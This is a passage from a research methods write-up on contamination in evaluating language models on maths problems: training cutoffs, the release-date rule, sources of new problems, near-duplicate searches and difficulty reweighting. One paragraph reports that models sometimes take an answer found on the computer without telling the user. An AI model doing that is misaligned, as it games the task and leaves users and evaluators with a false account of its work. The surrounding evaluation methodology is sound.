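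An effective cutoff is therefore the date of the best-represented version of a text, which may be years before the training data ends. Someone who took 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff might have treated a 2021 exam as unseen, even though the data continued into 2023. The method also requires token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, needed only the models' answers. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, such as an actor's death. That left about seven questions for each week. An autorater scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then searched for dates when a model's average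 score suddenly fell.

The average for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, which fits its declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect separate phases of training. The model also refused more questions after the first drop (46.8%, up from 28.7%), so some of the decline may come from caution rather than missing knowledge.

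Asking a model when its training data ends is a poor substitute for testing it. Pęzik and colleagues list a declared cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, but its scores dropped at September 2023, and its answer when asked was September 2021. Grok-4's answer was also too early, by about a year.

The score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The model may have known a little about later events, but guesses and grading errors could explain some of the remaining 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues tested another model on 252 questions from after its cutoff and attributed the 7.9% of answers that received full marks to grading errors.

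LLMLagBench estimates the earliest probable end of a model's training data. That is useful for choosing old problems, but a new problem has to come after the latest possible end. The benchmark's news questions also can't detect contest problems that a developer added during post-training. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025, scores lower on questions about news from July 2024 onward. DeepSeek could still have trained it on contest problems from early 2025 without teaching it any recent news.

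### Two errors with different effects

If the training data ends later than stated, the model may have seen some of the supposedly new problems. If the model's knowledge ends earlier than stated, it may never have learned some of the supposedly old ones. Suppose that silent corrections occur in 4% of correct rollouts on memorised problems and 1% on unseen ones, and that every problem contributes the same number of correct rollouts:

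| Situation | Rate on old set | Rate on new set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers date both sets correctly | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| The model memorised half of the new set | 4% | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| The model never learned half of the old set | 2.5% | 1% | 1.5 points |

Both errors make recall look less important than it is. But in a study that uses only new problems, the first error could invalidate the result, and the second doesn't matter. The researchers would find a rate of 2.5% and conclude that none of it came from recall, when 1.5 percentage points did. If the model never made silent corrections without recall, they might wrongly report that it makes them on unseen problems.

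The errors also need different remedies. Researchers can protect the new set by choosing a later exam. For the old set, they can choose widely copied problems from well before the reliable knowledge cutoff, then use the completion test described in the previous section to check whether the model recognises them.

An exam held between a model's reliable knowledge cutoff and its training data cutoff is unsuitable for both the pre-cutoff and post-cutoff sets, because the model may have seen the problems but not learned them well. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these cutoffs are January 2025 and July 2025, so the 2025 AIME, held in February, falls between them.

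### The release-date rule

A developer has to finish training a version before releasing it. If a problem first appeared after that release, it can't have been in the training data, whatever the developer has stated about the cutoff. This reasoning covers every stage of training, including post-training. It leads to a rule with three conditions:

1. The problem's first publication came after the release of the exact version being tested.
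2. The weights have not changed since that release.
3. The model has no web search or other access to new information during the test.

The second condition is easiest to meet with open weights, because researchers can download and keep the files. Pęzik and colleagues describe the release date as a hard upper bound for these models but a less reliable one for models available only through an API. With a hosted snapshot, researchers have to trust the developer's promise not to change it. They can reduce the risk by running a new exam within a day or two of its publication, which leaves the developer little time to train on it and makes even an alias fairly safe.

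The third condition matters because a model that can search the web may find a published solution even if it isn't in the training data. Consumer chat products may search without being asked. In an API, search is usually a separate tool that researchers can leave out of the request, and according to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation's administrators can also disable it. Researchers should also leave out code tools with internet access and remove any files that contain the answers.

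Models sometimes use an answer they find on the computer without telling the user. Anthropic measured how often Claude did this on programming tasks where the answer was available, for instance in a newer version of the software, and found that Sonnet 5.5 did it less often than Sonnet 5. In a maths study, if a model made an error and then took the answer from a file, its trace could look like a silent correction. If a study has to allow tools, researchers should save every tool call along with the trace.

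The rule is reliable only if the organisers kept the problems secret until the exam. Even then, it can't exclude older near-duplicates, which researchers have to search for separately.

### Checking real cases

The table applies the first condition to several pairs of models and contests:

| Model version | Release | Contest | Contest date | Contest after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Putnam 2024 | December 2024 | No |
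| DeepSeek-R1, original | January 2025 | AIME 2025 | February 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | AIME 2025 | February 2025 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | AIME 2025 | February 2025 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | AIME 2025 | February 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | August 2025 | AIME 2025 | February 2025 | No |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | August 2025 | AIME 2026 | February 2026 | Yes |

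Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models on the 2024 Putnam, which was held on December 7. Anthropic has stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended in November, so the problems were probably new to it. But the snapshot, claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, is dated more than ten weeks after the exam, so the problems could in principle have entered during post-training. The 2025 Putnam would have satisfied the rule for this model.

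The original DeepSeek-R1 was released only a few weeks before AIME 2025, so the problems are newer than its training data. DeepSeek published its weights, so researchers can still test that exact version. The May update, R1-0528, came out after the contest, so its release date can't show that the problems are newer than its training data. If a paper names only "DeepSeek-R1", readers can't tell which version it used. The two are easy to confuse. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, list a January 2025 release date for R1-0528.

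Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, shows why the year in a contest's name isn't enough to establish that its problems are newer than the training data. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) collected 100 traces from the model for each of 60 AIME problems, half from 2024 and half from 2025. It found that backtracking tended to persist and cluster late in incorrect traces, a finding that doesn't depend on the problems being new to the model.

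Alibaba released Qwen3-8B about two months after the 2025 contest, so its training data could have included problems from both years. A study of silent corrections therefore can't safely treat the 2024 problems in these 6,000 traces as old and the 2025 ones as new. The model scored 73.2% on the 2024 problems and 64.5% on the 2025 ones, but this difference doesn't establish that the later problems were new, because they may have been harder.

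Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, provide a good example of checking dates contest by contest. Their training method has one model both write misleading hints for maths problems and learn to solve the problems despite them. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two of the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released in August 2025, then compared the release dates with those of their test sets:

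- AIME 2024 is older than all three models, so they could not exclude contamination.
- AIME 2025 is new for Qwen2.5 but not for the Qwen3 models.
- AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, are new for all three.
- IMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad-level problems, came out in November 2025, after all three models. Zhang and colleagues warn that some of its individual problems may be older.

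The warning about IMO-Bench applies to any collection, because each problem has to be dated from when it first became public. The same paper has evidence that a model's scores are a poor guide to the age of the problems. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 48.8% on AIME 2025, which it may have seen, and 56.8% on AIME 2026, which it can't have seen.

Zhang and colleagues add that Qwen2.5 originally scored only 10.2% on AIME 2024, which suggests it had not reliably memorised complete solutions. This eases concern about the score more than it does about a study of silent corrections, where recalled answers could account for many of the few correct rollouts.

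The dates in the audit apply to the original models, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had extra training on two collections of maths problems. One of these, DAPO-Math-17K, came out in March 2025, a month after AIME 2025. That contest is therefore new for the original Qwen2.5, but it is new for the retrained version only if DAPO-Math-17K contains none of its problems. Researchers can check this because the collection is public. The 2026 contests don't raise this issue, since both collections are older.

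### What the rule costs

The main drawback of the rule is that researchers have to wait for new problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and June 9, 2026 as its release date. The rule excludes the AIME and HMMT contests of February 2026, even though they took place after the stated cutoff. A researcher who wanted to use the AIME would have to wait until February 2027. By then Fable 5 would no longer be Anthropic's latest model, since Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5 available until June 2027, so the researcher could count on only about four months for the study and any attempt to repeat it.

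The rule also can't help people who test a model before its release, such as the developer's safety team. The developer knows when it last changed the weights, so its staff can use problems published after that date. To let outsiders verify this, the developer could publish a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if they do, before the exam takes place. After the release, anyone with access to the weights could check them against the hash.

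When waiting isn't practical, researchers can use problems published between the stated cutoff and the model's release. They should report these as "probably new", separately from problems that satisfy the rule. If the silent-correction rate is much higher in the "probably new" group, leakage is one possible reason.

### What a paper should report

A paper that uses post-cutoff problems should state:

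- the exact model ID or weight files, and the dates of the first and last rollouts
- the training data cutoff, the reliable knowledge cutoff and the release date, with a saved copy of the documentation
- any training after release, including the researchers' own, and the data it used
- the date when each problem and its solution first became public
- which problems came out after the release, and which only after the stated cutoff
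- evidence that the model had learned the old problems
- whether the model had access to search, code execution or files, with logs of any tool use
- the version and cutoff of the autorater

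## Finding new problems and checking that they are new

Researchers who follow the release-date rule can find new problems without waiting for the next annual AIME, because other contests take place throughout the year and some websites publish new problems every week. For a study of silent correction, a good source has answers that are hard to guess, worked solutions to compare the model's steps with, and a reliable date of first publication. Few sources have all three, and even a recent problem may have a nearly identical older problem online.

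### What each source offers

The supply figures below are rough, and the last column describes what usually happens.

| Source | Yearly supply | How to check answers | Reference solution | When solutions appear online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer contests (AIME, HMMT) | About 145 from four contests | A program compares final answers | Yes, from organisers or volunteers | Within days |
| Proof contests (USAMO, IMO, Putnam) | 24 | Experts grade each proof | Yes, often several per problem | Within days |
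| National exams | Dozens per country | Official answer key | Often, from teachers and tutoring firms | Same day |
| Programming contests | Several hundred | Hidden test cases | Working programs, sometimes with an explanation | Soon after the contest |
| Weekly puzzles | About 50 per column | Published answer | Usually a short one | About a week later |
| Forum problems with timestamps | Thousands | Answers taken from replies | Yes, but of uneven quality | Often in the same thread |
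| New research papers | Hundreds | Comparison with the paper's result | The paper's own proof | Before anyone writes the question |
| Later events | Almost unlimited | The outcome | None for most forecasts | When the event happens |

*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on maths contests soon after they take place. Its calendar has AIME and HMMT in February (30 problems each), the USAMO, an American olympiad, in March (6), BRUMO and SMT in April (30 and 53), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July (6) and the Putnam in December (12). Of these 167 problems a year, 143 have a short final answer. Several student contests in November add more. Claude Fable 5.1 was released on September 1, 2026, so those November contests were the first on the calendar to satisfy the release-date rule for that model.

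Short-answer contests are the most convenient source of new problems. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model is unlikely to guess it. MathArena's program converts each answer to a standard algebraic form and compares it with the official one. A language model also checks the answer, and people review any disagreement between the two. These checks matter because a single grading error can affect the results on a set of only 30 problems.

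The number of usable problems varies from year to year. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, after MathArena dropped those that asked for proofs or constructions. AIME is also becoming too easy for the best models. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs it on new models because the top score reached 98.13% (*AIME*, 2026). AIME remains useful for weaker models, which make more of the mistakes that such a study needs.

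Proof contests provide the best reference solutions, but only 24 problems a year, and the proofs need expert graders. MathArena had two people grade every proof, using a marking scheme that its experts wrote because contests rarely publish theirs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2025 Putnam accepted solutions from models and had the official jury grade them. But a jury reads only the finished proof, and a model may make an error in its reasoning trace that doesn't appear there, so researchers still have to label the trace separately.

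Programming contests are a plentiful source of new problems, and their hidden tests make a lucky answer unlikely. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) point to LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming problems, and LiveBench, which collects recent questions. But a working program is a weak reference for judging a reasoning trace, because several algorithms may solve the same problem and a wrong remark about an algorithm's speed may not affect the code.

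Weekly puzzles are useful because their answers are published after the questions, but many depend on wordplay or a single trick, so they have few intermediate steps to label.

Forums offer far more problems, but their dates are less reliable. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, extracted over 600,000 questions and answers from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for contest maths. They built a test set from its latest posts and found that models did worse on newer problems, which they suggest may be because the models had already seen the older ones. A timestamp shows only when someone posted a problem, so researchers should check whether it came from an older book or contest.

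New research papers can provide unusually strong evidence that an answer is new. Dekoninck and colleagues turn recent papers into monthly sets of short-answer questions, with 387 questions from December 2025 to October 2026. In the August set, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that resolved an open problem. An older source had described each of those answers as unknown, so an earlier near-duplicate is much less likely. However, the reference solutions are research proofs, which few labellers can follow.

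Researchers may not need to generate every reasoning trace themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* lists 1,734 problems from the MathArena project, with results for individual problems, and the project itself publishes the models' responses. Where the responses include full reasoning traces, a study could start by labelling those.

### Testing a model on the day of an exam

The Korean college entrance exam (CSAT) shows how quickly a prepared team can work. The 2026 exam took place on November 13, 2025, and 554,174 people registered or sat for it. The people who write the exam spend about 40 days in isolation beforehand, without phones or outside contact.

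For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) began digitising the maths questions when the exam authority published them at 14:10. Six people transcribed the questions and cropped the images, and a seventh checked their work. The team had built a template in advance, because the numbering, question types and marks stay the same from year to year. Within two hours they had digitised all 46 questions and started testing models.

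The team chose 24 models from a public AIME leaderboard on October 5 and required that each be released before the exam. They set the temperature to 0. Every model received the questions as text, with instructions in Korean or English, and models that accept images also received them in two formats with pictures.

With text and Korean instructions, GPT-5 Codex scored 100, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 21.7. The paper defines its score as a share of the available marks, but these figures match the share of questions answered correctly (46, 44 and 10 out of 46). The number of correct answers is more useful here because it is also the number of correct traces available for labelling.

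Most models finished within 100 minutes, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 565. A test that starts within a two-hour window may therefore end outside it, though this matters only for hosted models that a developer might update. Pyeon and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, and warn that a host's version may behave slightly differently from the developer's own.

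The study measured scores and didn't label steps. Its logs contain every full response, so other researchers could use the same design to look for silent corrections. The 13 short-answer questions would probably be the best ones to use, because the other 33 have five options each, which gives a model that has gone wrong a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. The short-answer questions are also harder, with the models averaging 68 on them and 91 on multiple choice. Repeated runs would be affordable for at least some models, since gpt-oss-20B completed the whole exam for about one cent.

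Pyeon and colleagues tested the models so soon after the CSAT was published that none could have trained on it. They argue that this timing also rules out training on similar problems, but the CSAT tests a fixed school curriculum, and a textbook or an earlier exam could contain a close match for one of its questions.

### Why questions about events are different

The result of an election held after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. Events therefore provide a steady stream of new questions, but most of these are unsuitable for studying derivations. If the question is who won, a model without web access can only guess. If the question calls for a forecast, the model may reason at length and answer "65%", but there is no reference solution to check the steps against. Many outcomes are also yes or no, so a poor argument often leads to the right answer.

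Models can also use remembered trends. Someone who knows how often governments win re-election can predict the next result better than chance, and the model tested by Arunkumar and colleagues did much the same with economic growth.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how background knowledge can look like leaked answers. Backtesting means asking a model to "forecast" events whose outcomes people already know. Zhang and Stadie applied the usual before-and-after comparison to five leading models, but only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions by date and compared the two halves.

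Performance was measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Four of the five models beat the human crowd's forecasts by a larger margin in the earlier half, with gaps of up to 0.061. None of the outcomes could have been in the training data, although an auditor would normally read this pattern as leakage. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and it helps most with events soon after the cutoff.

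This result depends on the developers' stated cutoffs covering all training data. Zhang and Stadie therefore also compared the models on questions from the same period, and all five gaps collapsed, which supports their interpretation. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from this kind of recency. Researchers need other evidence, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff or a comparison with a similar model that hasn't seen the answers. Using those methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose simple before-and-after gaps had looked suspicious.

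Leakage can also come through web search. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for about 390 forecasting questions, with date filters set to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page still contained major later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. In one case, the search returned a 2016 article on North Korean missiles whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

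The leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) supplements the date filter with a language model that screens the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that publish the outcomes. Turning search off, as the release-date rule requires, avoids the problem.

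Recent events are more useful when researchers supply the new facts and ask for a calculation. For instance, they could give a model the vote totals from last week's election and a formula for dividing 12 seats between the parties. The seat count then has a definite derivation with intermediate results, and the model can't have memorised the totals.

### Older versions of new problems

Tan and colleagues note that a recent publication date doesn't by itself make a test set clean. AIME 2025 was an early example. The day after the first of that year's two exams, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised by how well small models had done on it. He looked for similar problems with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report, and found the first question on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

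That AIME question asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The Quora question asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. The solution is short:

9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56

So *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, and their sum is 70. A model that remembered the bases from Quora would only have to add them.

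MathArena then used Deep Research to look online for problems similar to those on both AIME exams and the February HMMT. The search found similar problems for 8 of the 30 AIME questions and 1 of the 30 HMMT questions, mostly on question-and-answer sites. MathArena credits Papailiopoulos with two of the matches, for problems 3 and 5.

Some matches reveal the method but not the answer. Problem 17, the second question of the second AIME paper, asks for the sum of all positive integers *n* for which *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). Its match on Mathematics Stack Exchange asks when *n* + 3 divides *n*² + 27. Both can be solved by substituting the value of *n* that makes the divisor zero. For the AIME problem, *n* = −2 gives 39, so *n* + 2 must divide 39 and the sum is 49. For the older problem, *n* = −3 gives 36. Someone who knew the older solution would still have to work out the new answer,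 so the older problem isn't a near-duplicate in the strict sense.

According to MathArena, the matches were mostly for easier problems and did not affect the overall results. That may be true of scores, but such matches could matter a great deal in a study of a rare behaviour, for example if the study found three silent corrections and all of them came from the question on Quora.

Contest organisers also look for older versions of problems, but they miss some. Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, started an online discussion about whether contest problems can be completely new. Joseph Myers, who helped select the problems for the 2019 IMO, replied that the committee had rejected some because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. He also listed three IMO problems, from 2004, 2007 and 2018, that turned out to be already known. Duplicates can arise without copying,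 as in 1994, when Armenia and Australia independently submitted the two halves of the same problem.

### A search procedure

A search for identical wording can miss reworded versions of a problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for older versions of test problems. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training examples closest to each problem. A language model then judged whether those examples matched.

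The search found matches for 76% of a set of problems from the programming site Codeforces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a broader task or a text containing the key insight as a match, so these figures overstate the share of problems whose exact answers were available. The test problems also weren't new. Searches need to look beyond the top result because the closest example was a match for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, compared with 76% when the judge read the closest 100 in each part of the training data.

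For a new exam, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Run the models first.** A hosted search tool sends the problem to another company. Myers warns against entering problems into an AI model if they must not leak, and this matters most when organisers share them before publication.
2. **Rewrite each problem.** Search for its original wording, its mathematical core and a version without the particular numbers. For the AIME question above, "*b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7" would probably work better than the original sentence about bases.
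3. **Search several places.** Check forums, older contests, textbooks and research papers. If the training data is public, search that too. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions for which only a search allowing inexact matches had flagged contamination.
4. **Verify the dates.** El Lahib and colleagues' results show that search filters and page dates are unreliable, so look for an archived copy from before the model's release.
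5. **Test each match by hand.** Ask someone to solve the new problem using the old solution and record exactly what it provides. This person shouldn't know which problems produced silent corrections.

The researchers can then apply a fixed rule:

| What the older source provides | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, or all but a trivial step | AIME 2025, problem 1 | Exclude from the new set |
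| The method, but not the answer | AIME 2025, problem 17 | Keep and flag; report results with and without it |
| Only the same topic or a standard technique | Any two questions about divisibility | Keep |

Excluding all eight AIME matches would be more cautious, but would leave only 22 problems. A search can miss an older version in a book or on a deleted page, so finding no match doesn't prove that a problem is new. Papers should therefore list the places searched and the matches found, so that others can add to them.

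### Does solving a variant count as reasoning?

Myers saw no sharp line between recognising a problem and solving it. He argued that some similarity to earlier problems is inevitable, especially in easier contests, and that much of problem solving is spotting familiar ideas and combining them. In his view, an AI that has seen a similar problem has no unfair advantage over a human contestant who has seen it too. Papailiopoulos was less sure. He had some sympathy for calling this generalisation, but thought reinforcement learning might also be sharpening the model's memories.

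Spiesberger and colleagues object that such familiarity makes test scores hard to interpret. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on variants of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both that half and the half whose variants it hadn't seen, but it didn't clearly improve on a related test of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to describe a model getting better at a test without getting better at similar tasks. The comparison is weak, because the model scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout.

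Their results still suggest that training on variants can affect a model differently from training on exact copies. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied problems but only 2.4 points on the others, which looks like recall. Variants raised it by 8.7 points on the problems they were based on and 7.2 points on the others, which looks more like practice. But this difference wasn't consistent, as exact copies of MuSR problems helped equally with the copied problems and the others.

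A study of silent correction can avoid part of this disagreement by checking only whether the older source could have supplied the value that corrected the trace. Suppose that on problem 17, a model writes 3 × 13 = 36 and then correctly lists the divisors of 39. The Stack Exchange problem leads to 36, so a memory of it might explain the error but not the correction. Now suppose that on problem 1, the model writes 63 instead of 56 and then gives the correct bases, 21 and 49. Those bases are the answer to the Quora question, so recall could plausibly explain the correction even though the exam is newer than the model.

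## Matching old and new problems for difficulty

A new exam can be free of leaks and near-duplicates and still be harder than the old one. A harder exam lowers a model's score, but it can raise or lower the rate of silent corrections, because harder problems give the model more chances to make a mistake and also make each mistake harder to repair. Researchers therefore have to account for difficulty before they attribute a gap between old and new problems to recall.

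### Flawed working on easy and hard problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. The team collected solutions by 12 open models to problems from four public test sets, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each. The share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K's school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. The pattern held for every model.

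Longer solutions explain only a little of this increase. GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps and Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If every step had the same chance of being wrong, going from five steps to eight would raise the rate from 3.5% to between 5% and 6%. Most of the increase must come from individual steps being harder to get right.

The experts also counted missing justifications and errors that may not have affected the answer, so these figures aren't silent-correction rates. The problems were public, so recall may have contributed. But the figures show how much a process measure can vary when only the difficulty changes.

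Labels also become less reliable as problems get harder. When a GSM8K solution had no errors, the first three experts agreed on this 95.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% on Omni-MATH. For solutions with errors, they agreed on where the first one occurred 66.7% of the time on GSM8K and 47.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts couldn't agree. A harder new exam may therefore have more mislabelled traces as well as more errors.

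### Which traces survive

The silent-correction rate covers only correct rollouts, so it leaves out every trace in which an error led to a wrong answer. This selection affects hard problems much more than easy ones. Here is an invented example with 1,000 rollouts of each kind:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a serious error | 50 | 600 |
| Error silently corrected | 5 | 15 |
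| Error openly corrected | 40 | 185 |
| Error never corrected, answer wrong | 5 | 400 |
| Correct answers | 995 | 600 |
| Silent corrections ÷ correct answers | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Silent corrections ÷ rollouts with an error | 10% | 2.5% |

The model is a quarter as likely to silently correct an error on hard problems as on easier ones, yet its silent-correction rate is five times higher on hard problems. The result could also go the other way. If the model had silently corrected only 2 of the 600 errors, and never corrected the other 13, the rate on hard problems would be 2 ÷ 587, or 0.3%.

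The measure in the last row of the table doesn't select on correct answers, so it is worth reporting alongside the usual rate. It takes more work, because someone has to label the failed rollouts too, and it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because errors on harder problems are still harder to repair.

On the hardest problems, the only traces that reach the right answer may be a few unusual ones. The blog Lemmata (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 got the right answer to problem 14 of the first 2025 AIME paper once, with completely wrong reasoning, and attributes this to luck. The rate of invalid reasoning among o1's correct answers to that problem was therefore 100%, but it was based on a single trace.

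### Reweighting

Suppose the rates from the table, 0.5% on easy problems and 2.5% on hard ones, apply whatever the date of the problem. Recall then plays no part, but the old and new sets can still differ:

| | Share of correct traces from easy problems | Share from hard problems | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 80% | 20% | 0.9% |
| New set | 40% | 60% | 1.7% |
| New set, reweighted to the old mix | 80% | 20% | 0.9% |

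The old rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 0.9%, and the new rate is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 1.7%. Reweighting keeps the new set's rate at each level of difficulty but combines these rates in the old set's proportions:

reweighted new rate = sum over difficulty levels of (level's share of old correct traces × new set's rate at that level)

The gap disappears. Epidemiologists use the same method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

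The shares are percentages of correct traces, not of problems. Suppose an old set has 60 easy and 40 hard problems, and the model tries each once. If it solved all the easy problems and 15 of the hard ones, 60 of its 75 correct traces would be for easy problems, which is the 80% in the table.

A difference in difficulty can also hide the effect of recall. If recall added 0.8 percentage points to the old set's rate, both sets would have a rate of 1.7%, and a researcher might conclude that recall had no effect. Reweighting the new set to match the old set's difficulty would lower the new set's rate to 0.9% and reveal the 0.8-point effect.

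In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7. The proofs covered 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. All three models did better on problems from before their stated cutoffs than on later ones. Ma and colleagues treated this as a sign of contamination, but noted that differences in difficulty might also play a part.

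However, the two groups contained different contests. The Putnam had the highest average marks, and there was no 2025 Putnam in the data. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 36 Putnam problems were therefore in the older group. The last column below reweights the published contest averages so that the older group has the same mix of contests as the newer one:

| Model | Older problems | Newer problems | Gap | Gap with the same contest mix |
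|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 3.02 | 2.59 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.73 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The mix of contests accounted for more than half of o3's gap and about a quarter of the gap for each of the other two models. The remaining gaps could come from contamination or from harder papers within the same contest.

The results for individual contests give little support to the idea that models score higher on older problems simply because they saw them in training. The IMO was the only contest where all three models scored lower on the newer problems. On the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), o3 scored 1.46 marks higher on the newer problems, while Gemini scored 2.12 lower. Both models were given the same six new problems, so a harder exam alone can't explain why one improved and the other declined. With so few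 problems, a couple of unusually good or bad proofs could account for much of the difference.

Researchers should report the rates at each level of difficulty as well as the reweighted total, because recall may matter more at some levels than others. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the results of ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified after removing tasks it had identified as contaminated. The systems' success rates fell by more than 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours, but by less than 10% on those estimated at under an hour. These falls are relative, so they look larger when the initial success rate is low, but they suggest that recall helps most on tasks where reasoning is likely to fail.

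*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, shows how sorting tasks by difficulty can change a conclusion. An agent using o4-mini did much better on easy tasks from before the model's cutoff than on easy tasks from after it (64.6 against 42.1 on the paper's accuracy measure). But among medium and hard tasks, it did better on the newer ones. The paper found no consistent advantage for older tasks, though it had only 40 tasks split among the groups.

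### Matching on human scores

Reweighting requires some measure of difficulty, and the scores of human contestants are an obvious choice because a model's training data can't affect them. *MathArena* used them to compare models on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME and HMMT. Suppose the top 5% of contestants scored at least 10 out of 15 in 2025 but only 8 in 2024. We would expect a model that scored 10 in 2025 to score 8 in 2024. If it scored 11 in 2024, it would be 3 questions, or 20 percentage points, above the expected score.

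On AIME, most models were 10 to 20 points above the line, which MathArena interprets as contamination of the 2024 exam. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was nearly 60 points above it. That figure is hard to take literally, because the model scored 33.3% in 2025 and would have needed around 90% in 2024 if the two exams were equally hard. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, perhaps because that contest is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

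Lemmata instead found the early results reassuring about contamination, because the leading models' scores on the first 2025 exam paper were in line with their 2024 scores. Both observations could be correct. If people found the 2025 exam easier, models should have improved too, and a model whose score stayed the same would be above the human line for 2024.

Human scores are of little use as a baseline for the strongest models, because too few people score as high as these models to give a reliable comparison. On AIME 2025, the top 1% of contestants averaged 84.4%, while GPT-5 scored 95%.

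People and models also find different problems hard. On problem 4 of the first 2025 AIME paper, many people answered 118 instead of 117 because they counted one solution twice, but the models consistently avoided this mistake. Problem 2 has a short geometric solution that people can spot, but the models worked through it with coordinates. In one MathArena comparison, average accuracy across all models was 64.6% in number theory and 39.3% in combinatorics. Two exams with identical human scores could differ in difficulty for a model if one had more combinatorics, so researchers should also match the mix of subjects.

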